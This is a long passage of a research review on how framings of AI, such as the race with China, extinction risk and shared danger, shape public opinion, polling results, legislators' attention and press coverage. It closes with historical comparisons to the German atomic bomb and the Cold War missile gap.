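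A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles on catastrophic risks from AI, which Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet. One passage compared the power of future AI to that of nuclear weapons. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning that the observed change was about 147,000 times as probable if opinions really had shifted as it was if they had not.

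The packet's other effects are less certain. Readers also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but they answered different questions about it before and after reading, which could explain some of the change. The experiment found no clear evidence that the packet made people more worried about losing control of AI, although that is a central theme of writing on catastrophic risk. With only 97 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

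The Doomsday result does not show that the nuclear comparison changed anyone's mind, because the comparison was one passage among many pages of warnings. Together with the articles from 2024, the result suggests that people respond more to what a text says about AI than to the words it uses. This agrees with the experiments on political metaphors, where changing single words had almost no effect on average and changing the whole text had a larger one. Hou and colleagues caution that repeated exposure to anthropomorphic language could still have effects that would not show up in one reading session.

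### Extinction and present harms

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments in the United States and Britain. They varied how they presented AI's risks to participants and then measured concern about different dangers. The main finding, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, was that concern about current problems remained high even after people had read dramatic warnings. Throughout, participants worried more about bias, misinformation and job losses than about an AI catastrophe.

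The study had 10,800 participants, many more than most framing experiments, so the researchers are less likely to have missed a substantial distraction effect. They also don't seem to have been hoping to vindicate people who warn of extinction. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Hoes called extinction "sci-fi doom" when announcing the result. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Gilardi concluded that public debate should cover both immediate and future challenges.

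The finding applies to what individuals worry about. A person can become more afraid of one danger without becoming less afraid of another, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day of hearings on extinction has one day fewer for discrimination. The experiments refute the claim that extinction stories make the public indifferent to present harms, but they do not show whether such stories take up time and money that institutions would otherwise spend on those harms.

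Campaigners want to know which kind of message gets people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the scenario to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead, and say that a test of messages on 1,063 people supports this advice.

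An experiment Choi published in 2023 fits their argument, since people perceived greater risks from AI when they read that its effects would come soon rather than in the distant future. But Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilize the public, and a message that raises concern in a survey may not persuade anyone to attend a meeting. The two kinds of message may also serve different goals. Someone who becomes worried about their job may support retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would limit how fast companies develop more powerful systems.

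The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on language, tested messages about bias and social power. Its toolkit *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is for advocates and organizers who want to influence how the public understands AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends two metaphors, that AI "echoes" society's biases and that it "amplifies" them. The institute also recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, partly because this makes fears of an existential threat less prominent.

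Three survey experiments tested 32 short messages on 7,867 American adults. Each participant read one message, or none in the control groups, and then answered questions that the researchers combined into scores out of 100. People who read that AI amplifies bias scored 4.0% lower than the control group on the belief that AI is unbiased. The echo metaphor by itself raised the belief that biased AI causes harm by 1.8%, which was not statistically significant. A version that also described how powerful people control AI raised that belief by 6.5%.

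The extra claim about power may therefore have mattered more than the image of an echo. The figures probably also overstate the effects of the recommended messages, because when researchers test 32 messages and recommend the ones that did best, some will have done well by chance. The results FrameWorks Institute published to support its recommendations concern beliefs about AI. They do not show that the messages increased support for particular policies, although the surveys asked about that too.

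FrameWorks also held group discussions and interviews. Some participants who had feared that AI might take over seemed reassured when they read that it is not conscious. The institute counts this as progress, because people then focused on what they could control. But a system does not need to be conscious to cause a disaster or act against its makers' wishes, so the reassurance may have been misplaced. The survey experiments ended in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, when few people had seen an AI system carry out long tasks by itself. A message about AI's dependence on people might be less convincing now.

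### No direct test of the race against the commons

None of these experiments compares the AI race narrative with a description of AI as a commons or a joint problem, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so either. This is a serious gap, because people often state the effect of the race metaphor as though researchers had measured it. Stone, for example, writes that the metaphor emphasises speed and could lead to policies that favour quick wins over long-term ethical concerns. The support for this is a 2017 paper in which Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that race rhetoric is dangerous but do not test its effect on anyone.

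A direct test would need at least three groups, all given the same facts about American and Chinese AI companies. One text would describe the companies as competitors in a race, another would describe them as users of a shared margin of safety, and a third would avoid both images as far as possible. The researchers would then ask each person about policies and about what they expected China to do. The second question would help show whether the race text works by changing expectations, as the names of games seem to, or by changing what people want.

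In all the experiments described so far, researchers chose what participants read. *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, instead collected metaphors for AI from Americans, in over 12,000 responses. As the title indicates, these range from a tool to a thief. Like the analogies in Maas's list, both describe AI rather than the contest to build it. Collecting metaphors is a good way to find out which images people already hold before a campaign begins, but it cannot establish whether the image of a thief makes people distrust AI or whether people who already distrust AI choose that image.

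### Whether Americans want to win a race

Differences in question wording explain much of the apparent disagreement among polls about whether Americans want their country to race for AI leadership. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI on a scale from 0 to 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 3,488 people were asked a similar question, with answers in words rather than numbers. Neither question mentioned anything the country would have to give up to lead.

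Other polls asked people to weigh caution against staying ahead of other countries. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would want stricter AI rules even if the lead might pass to China. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for caution, asked 1,040 Americans to choose between two approaches. TIME reported that one was "taking a careful controlled approach" that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and the other was moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI".

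| Poll | Cost of leading in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | None | 72% rate US leadership at least 6 out of 10 in importance; 37% rate it 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | None | 43% call US leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Looser rules | A majority prefer stricter rules |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Less control over dangerous tools | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans prefer the careful approach |

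RAND's and Pew's figures are closer than they look. RAND's 72% includes people who chose 6 or 7, who might well have answered "somewhat important" in Pew's survey. Pew's headline figure would have been 77% if it had included the "somewhat important" answers.

RAND concluded that the public seems to agree that winning the AI race should be a top national priority. Its questions do not support so strong a conclusion, because respondents did not have to rank AI leadership against other priorities. People can sincerely give leadership a 10 and also give a 10 to safety, cheap electricity and secure jobs. In March 2025, Change Research found that a majority of voters wanted to maintain America's lead and slow down China's AI development. A majority also wanted stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive, and most chose the rules when they had to pick between the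 two.

The questions with trade-offs are still not neutral. The AI Policy Institute mentioned terrorists in its description of the careful approach and gave the faster approach no benefit except being first. A pollster who favoured racing could have described the faster approach as protecting American soldiers from Chinese weapons. Asking whether people would accept stricter rules even if it meant losing the lead also assumes that rules make the country lose its lead, which is part of the AI race narrative. Someone who thinks that safety rules would make American AI more trustworthy, and so more successful, has no way to say so.

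Another question in the same poll shows that voters can want both American leadership in AI and restraint. TIME reported that half of the voters wanted the United States to use its lead to impose strict safety rules and tests, so that no country would build a powerful AI system. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. The more popular option depends on America being ahead, so a politician could cite it to support either speed or caution.

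America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, came closest to measuring how mentioning China changes people's answers about AI. It asked people about AI development in the United States, raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked again. Support for policies that limit rapid development fell from 66% to 50%, while support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%.

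A shift of about 15 percentage points is large by the standards of this research. But the poll had no control group that answered the question twice without hearing about China, and people may change an answer because they think the pollster expects it. In the crime experiments by Steen and colleagues, opinions moved between the two rounds of questions whichever word people read. Even after the shift in the poll, more people wanted limits than wanted maximum speed.

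This result seems to conflict with GovAI's experiment, in which a nationalist article about staying ahead of China had no effect. GovAI asked about military investment, though, while the later poll asked about AI development in general. Timing could also explain the difference, because the poll's respondents first answered before the pollster raised the Chinese threat, whereas everyone in GovAI's survey had already read about an arms race with China. A first reminder of a rival might change opinions, while further arguments about the same rival have little effect. If so, the AI race narrative may now have less effect on Americans, because most of those who follow the news have heard it many times.

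President Trump says that the United States is leading China in AI, but only 12% of Pew's respondents thought the United States was more advanced, while 36% thought China was and 33% were not sure. Views on the importance of American leadership in AI also varied by party and age. Leading was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. These differences could come from the stories each group hears or from long-standing attitudes to China or national strength. A RAND finding gives some support to the second explanation. People who were more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership, which suggests that their view of China did not come from what they knew about AI.

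The alternatives in a question can matter as much as the costs. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
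| A ban on more powerful systems or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

A campaigner could report that 63% of voters want a ban and an opponent that only 21% do, both using answers the same people gave on the same day. The answers are consistent, because someone who prefers standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, will choose a ban only when standards are not on offer. The same survey found that 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one without AI-specific rules, but 38% would if the alternative was one with safeguards.

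The institute tried eight wordings of questions about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute favours regulation and chose the wordings, so a pollster opposed to regulation might find less support. But Fox News and Change Research, which have no mission to promote regulation, also found majorities for putting protection first. Wording can change support for oversight by about 20 points and can make a ban look popular or unpopular, but none of these polls found a majority for unregulated racing.

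### Cooperation with other countries

Americans are much less united on working with other countries on AI, which a shared-risk framing also calls for. A May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters found that 80% would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, but 51% wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries and 49% preferred that it act independently (Fox News, 2026). Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it.

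Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern across seven countries. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which they preferred. Each regulation aimed at safety or innovation, relied on government or on companies, and operated nationally or internationally. These features were combined at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one influenced the choice. Unlike RAND's question, this design, called a conjoint experiment, makes people weigh one aim against another.

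Overall, people chose regulations aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, about four times the gap on either of the other features. They also tended to prefer international regulation, especially for AI in warfare. But this preference was absent in the two countries whose cooperation matters most, as Americans showed no clear leaning and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Chinese respondents' preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant.

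Distrust probably accounts for some of the American reluctance. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. They resemble stag hunt players who have little confidence in the other side. Telling them more about the shared danger may not change their minds, and a credible way to verify compliance might do more. GovAI's respondents were somewhat more hopeful when asked about particular problems. On average, they put the likelihood that China and the United States would cooperate at 48% for making AI systems follow human values and 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy.

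Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elite respondents, who were highly educated, had high incomes and held managerial or professional jobs, with everyone else. The elite group still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly. If officials resemble this group more than they resemble the average voter, polls of the general public will overstate how willing officials are to slow AI development for safety.

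## Evidence from lawmakers and policy texts

Lawmakers seldom take part in framing experiments, so most research on them relies on their speeches, posts and hearings. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, report an exception. In late 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. The emails offered information about AI and invited recipients to a webinar for state legislators that December.

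### Emails to state legislators

Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about AI's social and ethical effects. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff describe two of the stories, one about growing competition between the United States and China and the other about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

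An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories were as effective as expert information, even on such a technical subject.

Their abstract and blog summary give these increases but not the share of control offices that engaged, so readers can't tell how large the effect was in practice. If 5% of control offices engaged, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 6.7%, or about 40 extra offices if a third of the 7,300 received a story. If 20% engaged, the same increase would mean about 165 extra offices. The control email linked to an organisation's website, which is less inviting than a story or a fact sheet, so some of the increase may have little to do with how the email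 described AI.

The comparison between competition and ethics mostly avoids this problem, and it is more relevant to the AI race narrative. At the end of 2021, state legislators engaged as much with the version about ethics as with the one about competition with China, whatever their party. Members of Congress, who deal with foreign policy, might have reacted differently. The experiment also did not compare competition with a description of AI as a danger to everyone.

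Legislators in states with less experience of AI legislation engaged more with both stories and expert information, and may have just wanted to learn. The result therefore does not clearly show that stories have most influence on legislators who are new to a subject, as one might expect from the crime experiments, where a metaphor worked only when it came before the facts.

Schiff and Schiff's experiment is good evidence that stories help to get an issue noticed, but it measured clicks and webinar registrations and did not test whether stories change what legislators decide. A legislator may open a story about China out of curiosity and then vote as before. Stories can also reduce support for a policy. *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) reports that stories in favour of public investment in childcare sometimes had this effect on state legislators.

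### The public and Congress on Twitter

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined whether the public's way of talking about AI spreads to Congress. Schiff searched 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019, for keywords belonging to three frames: innovation (economic growth and productivity), ethics (problems such as bias and threats to human rights), and competition (the danger of losing an AI contest to China). One text could count towards several frames.

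At the start of 2017, members of Congress hardly mentioned ethics or competition when they tweeted about AI. By the end of 2019, about half of their AI tweets touched on ethics and about a quarter on competition.

To estimate influence, Schiff counted weekly tweets and calculated how many more Congress sent in weeks when the public sent more. Two counts that both grow over three years can look related even if they are not, so Schiff used a regression with ARIMA errors, which accounts for trends and for the similarity between consecutive weeks. The last two columns of the table show the estimated change in Congress's weekly tweets when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher.

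| Frame | Share of public AI tweets | Share of Congress's AI tweets | Extra tweets by Congress per week | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 0.46 (+20%) | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 0.26 (+13%) | 0.149 |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 0.03 (+4%) | 0.733 |
| All AI tweets | | | 1.49 (+22%) | 0.003 |

In the other direction, the public's tweets rose by only 2.4% when Congress tweeted more. Schiff reads this contrast as a sign that the public leads and Congress follows. But a relationship within the same week does little to show which group leads, and the two estimates are about equally statistically significant. The percentages probably differ because Congress sent only about seven AI tweets a week, a number that easily doubles or halves, while the public sent about 31,000.

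Schiff's other method is better suited to finding out whether the public or Congress paid attention first. It uses tweets and newspaper articles from the previous two weeks to predict attention in the current week. Public attention predicted later attention in Congress, accounting for about 9–10% of its variation, but not the reverse. Again, this held for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition.

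Schiff concludes that the public has no special influence on Congress when the topic is ethics. The results support that, but they do not show that the public has less influence on ethics than on innovation, because the gap between 13% and 20% could easily be due to chance with so few tweets. Members of Congress talked about competition more and more, yet the public's tweets about it had almost no relationship to theirs. Schiff suggests that members may have listened to military and geopolitical experts instead. If so, Congress took up the AI race narrative without the public, or at least the people who use #AI, taking it up first. Those people are unlikely to resemble voters in general.

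### Race language in the press

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has twice measured how often the press describes AI as a contest. For *Mainframes* (2020), CSET searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* published between 2012 and 2019. The competition frame included phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles using this frame grew, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015.

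CSET also recorded what each article used the frame for. Most used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to call for change or to criticise the frame itself. The count therefore includes articles arguing that AI is not an arms race. The Americans most likely to use the frame to call for change were from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

For *Contending Frames* (2021), CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared how often four frames appeared. By 2020, the competition frame was about as common as the other three combined. "Killer Robots" had appeared in almost as large a share of AI articles as competition in 2015, but by 2020 it was the least common of the four. "Economic Gold Rush" peaked in 2018 and ranked second in 2020, ahead of "World Without Work".

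Competition was the most common of these four frames, but more than 95% of the articles used none of them, so it appeared in fewer than 5%. Many of the articles were plain financial reports. Schiff, by contrast, found competition keywords in 69% of the *New York Times* articles. The newspapers and years differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the methods. Schiff counted any article with at least one keyword, which a long article is more likely to contain, while CSET looked for descriptions of AI development as a contest. Any claim that the race narrative is dominant or rare in the news should therefore come with an explanation of how the articles were counted.

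CSET noticed that specialist foreign policy outlets later described AI in more varied ways, while general newspapers converged on describing it as a competition. It suggested that the specialists' language between 2012 and 2015 may have encouraged the general public to see AI as a contest. The order of events fits this explanation, but general reporters may instead have been responding to government actions, such as China's publication of a national AI plan in 2017.

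### Texts since ChatGPT

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) extend the record to mid-2024 in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They used software to find groups of related words in 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets, rather than starting from a list of frames. They also discussed the results in 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. The groups include ones about tension between the United States and China, international agreements, cancer treatment and robot vacuum cleaners. By Entman's definition these are topics rather than frames, since "vacuum cleaners" suggests no problem, cause or remedy. Anthis and colleagues treat them as building blocks that people combine into fuller accounts.

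They identified three main debates in the texts and interviews: how to build AI, whether it is a tool or something more like a mind, and whether to slow down or speed up its development. None of CSET's four frames was directly about speed, so the last debate may have become more prominent since 2020, though the methods differ too much to measure any change.

The interviews also show that people adjust how they describe their work to suit their listeners. One AI professional told relatives that the job was selling data. Another, whose uncles work in software, let the family think of data science as a kind of software engineering. Neither had changed their own view of the work. A senator who talks publicly about an AI race may likewise have other reasons for a vote.

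Talk of competition seems to have become more common in Congress between 2023 and 2025. R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) compares two Senate hearings at which Sam Altman of OpenAI testified. In 2023, Altman urged a friendly subcommittee to regulate AI. At the 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz and many others made beating China a top priority, and Altman had also changed his approach. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes a similar change at international summits. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in 2023, but at the AI Action Summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he was there to discuss opportunity, not safety.

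However, Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and Republicans in 2025. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* reports a partisan divide, with many Republicans eager for the United States to keep pace with China. The language of Senate hearings could therefore have changed without any senator changing their mind, because different senators were choosing the subjects and witnesses.

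*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to extract the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. The North American newspaper articles were more likely to warn of risk, greed or bias, and less likely to stress competitiveness or cooperation.

Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI. North American newspapers were more negative about AI than newspapers elsewhere, but less negative about AI than about other subjects. In North America, 33% of AI articles were negative in tone, compared with 41% of the others. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions, but the gap fell to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, since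 a warning about AI is negative by nature. Counts of race language need a similar comparison with articles on other subjects, because journalists also describe elections, vaccines and space travel as races.

### Why counts and dates do not establish influence

Researchers who count frames first have to decide what belongs to each one. Stone tried to standardise these decisions by sorting 685 metaphors from an existing database into groups and checking the groups against 82 studies of political language. The resulting list of 49 frames is a coding scheme, so it does not measure which frames have become more common.

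Stone's categories also limit what a later count could find. The list has entries for war, games and races, but none for a commons or a shared danger, though "ecosystem" is probably close. Stone also gives "Deploying AI Safety" as an example of the war frame, although engineers talk of deploying any kind of software. Someone who followed the scheme closely might conclude that AI policy is full of war metaphors and that nobody describes AI as a commons.

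One sentence can contain opposing frames. According to Newsday, Representative Eli Crane asked witnesses whether, "in this AI race, we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". A researcher sorting texts by keyword would class this as competition if searching for "race" and as shared risk if searching for "destruction".

The gold rush image can support different conclusions. CSET associates it with optimism and large technology companies, but Senator Richard Blumenthal used it in 2023 to describe a lawless industry in which everybody was chasing gold and few officers were there to prevent crimes.

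Blumenthal's remark appears in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026), which analyzes 15 hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three recurring beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies need freedom to build AI that reflects American values. In Leach's account, industry witnesses promoted these beliefs and senators adopted them.

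Some of the examples do not establish that order. William Dally of Nvidia said at the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor at the first. Booker may have heard the phrase from someone else in the industry or simply used a common saying.

Even if the order were clear, it would not prove that a belief caused a decision. Blumenthal said a pause in AI development was not going to happen and then compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out a pause. But Blumenthal may have judged that a pause would never get through Congress, and used the gold rush comparison to explain why.

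The same event can prompt both a story about AI risk and a policy. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that in September 2026, after several prominent cyber incidents, members of both parties were proposing AI policies amid concern that developers could lose control of their most advanced models. Even if a word count showed that talk of shared danger increased just before the proposals appeared, the incidents could have prompted both, and might have led to the same proposals if politicians had described the incidents differently.

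*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments, codes what parties think AI will do to jobs separately from what they want done about it. Researchers can then see whether parties that describe the same threat also propose the same remedy. Proposals made in speeches may not become law, however, and *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of 35 public statements by African governments and the African Union, cautions that public framing does not necessarily reflect what governments put into practice.

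*How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) comes closer to the causal claim because it studies laws. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examined four legislative debates over AI regulation in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022, and surveyed 129 state legislators. They argue that supporters of regulation won votes from both parties partly by defining the problem in ways that avoided familiar partisan disputes. A related tactic, which they call "subsystem shopping", is to attach a new issue to whichever established policy area offers the best chance of success.

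However, all four debates ended in a law. If supporters of failed bills had defined their problems just as carefully, this tactic would not explain why the others passed. A stronger comparison would include similar bills that failed and check whether their supporters had framed them differently before anyone knew the outcome.

### A design that could show an effect on decisions

Researchers can run experiments on real legislative decisions. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer, 2018) reports an experiment that randomly assigned state legislators to receive research about pending proposals. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Zelizer explained that the aim was to see how information about a bill changes a legislator's position on it. Scott et al. (2023) also looked beyond clicks, testing whether emails from researchers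 made state legislators use more research evidence.

The same approach could test stories about AI. Suppose that several states are considering similar bills to require safety tests for advanced AI systems. Researchers would randomly assign legislators to one of three briefings on the bill. All three would contain the same facts, but one would describe AI development as a race, another would describe it as a shared danger, and the third would use neither description. The researchers would record each legislator's position beforehand, then use public records to see who sponsored, amended and voted for the bill. Random assignment would make the groups similar in their interests and the legislative rules they face, which is rare in real political debates.

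To learn whether a story affects a bill's passage, researchers would need to follow the bill to its final vote. According to *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, legislators start with inaccurate beliefs about what policies will cost, but seem to base their decisions on accurate ones by the time they vote. A story might therefore win a bill early sponsors without affecting whether it passes.

Legislators also learn from each other. The Niskanen Center describes research showing that when legislators join a new committee mid-term, their usual allies start to vote with them more often on that committee's subjects. If one legislator heard the race story and repeated it to a colleague who had received the plain briefing, the difference between the groups would shrink. To limit this, researchers could give everyone in a circle of close allies the same version. The finding also suggests that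 a story might influence a law by persuading one respected specialist, without reaching most members directly.

The largest obstacle is the number of legislators. If 20% of those who receive the plain briefing sponsor the bill, the researchers would need about 1,100 legislators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% in another group. That is 3,300 in all, and more if they assigned allies to the same group. A chamber with 150 members would provide only 50 per group, enough to detect a rise to about 45%. The metaphors in the crime experiments had much smaller effects than that. The experiment would therefore have to cover many states, which is possible only if they consider similar bills at about the same time.

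It would also test only one briefing. Researchers can't randomly assign officials to hear about either an AI race or a shared danger for ten years. To study such long-term exposure, they need private records from before a decision, such as minutes, memos and successive drafts of a bill. These can show whether officials had already settled on a policy when they heard the story, and whether anyone later changed the text because of it.

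## Historical cases: arms race fears in the nuclear age

Governments have declassified many memos and intelligence estimates about nuclear weapons, so historians can compare what officials believed about a rival with what the rival was doing. In the 1940s and again in the 1950s, many influential Americans thought a hostile dictatorship might beat them to a decisive weapon, and they greatly overestimated its progress. If belief in a race drives policy, the policy should have changed when officials' beliefs about the race changed.

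### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39. Physicists who had fled Europe's dictatorships soon warned that Germany might use it to build a bomb. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard gave this warning in America, and Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch gave it in Britain. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the American government spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of German work.

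American scientists were most afraid of a German bomb in mid-1942, as their own programme was moving from research to production. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015) points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence about the German project. Compton reasonably assumed that German physicists were as capable as his colleagues, but wrongly assumed that their government would make the same decision as his own. Wellerstein considers the fear genuine but also self-serving, because it supported Compton's case for speeding up the American work.

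The German army concluded in late 1941 that uranium research could not affect the outcome of the war, and it handed the project to a civilian agency. In June 1942, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*, the physicist Werner Heisenberg expressed scepticism at a decisive meeting with armaments officials. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. They estimate that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944 if it had begun an aggressive project by about mid-1940. Germany spent roughly 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, while the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, cost 2 billion dollars.

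Walker recounts that Heisenberg also invoked a rival, telling German leaders that they should continue the research because the Americans were probably working on a bomb. This won him strong support from Albert Speer, the armaments minister, but only for research. After the war Heisenberg said that in early 1942 he would not have had the "moral courage" to ask for 120,000 workers. Fear of a rival's bomb therefore accompanied a crash programme in the United States but only a small research project in Germany, which had less industry to spare and needed weapons that would be ready sooner. The fear may have been necessary for the Manhattan Project, but it was not enough on its own.

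The Allies gradually gave up the belief that they were racing Germany to build an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not making progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any evidence pointed the other way. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was telling some of them that there had been a serious race early in the effort. In November Samuel Goudsmit, who was inspecting captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb, and by the spring of 1945 the Allies were certain.

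The Manhattan Project did not slow down. According to Popp and colleagues, its workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, when Stimson was already describing the race in the past tense. Wellerstein names Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, after it became clear that Germany was not a competitor. The United States then used the bombs on Japan, although Rotblat told Makhijani that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb. Fear of Germany helps explain why the project started and grew so fast, but by 1944 it had factories, money and another possible use, so it could continue without that fear.

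### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Politicians still invoke Sputnik when a foreign advance alarms them, as some did after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful AI model in 2025. In November 1957 the Gaither Committee, a panel of outside experts that President Dwight Eisenhower had asked about civil defence, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

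Sputnik changed policy. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird list new aid for students and new or faster funding for about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. But Sputnik was evidence of Soviet missile capability as well as a symbol, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead a long way.

The forecasts of how many missiles would follow had a much weaker basis. Bird and Bird reprint a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the most influential forecast to an earlier mistake. Air Force intelligence had predicted about 500 Soviet long-range bombers, partly because it thought the Soviets would need that many to attack the United States. Economists at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) then worked out from the tail numbers of Soviet planes that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten. After Sputnik, the intelligence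 agencies dropped the bomber forecast and predicted 500 ICBMs instead.

In February 1960 a new estimate, published in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, found no sign of a Soviet crash programme but still predicted rapid growth. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compared its forecasts with the number of ICBM launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

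| Launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Main forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

Much of this overestimate was an honest mistake. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, so analysts expected them to deploy it widely. But the missile was so cumbersome that Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by announcing in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs.

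Budget interests also influenced the forecasts. In August 1960 the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA director favoured 400, and the Army and Navy thought 200 most likely. A large Soviet force would have justified the thousands of missiles the Air Force wanted, while the Army and Navy were competing with it for money. But even the Army and Navy predicted more than twice the actual number, so budgets explain why the forecasts differed better than they explain why all of them were too high.

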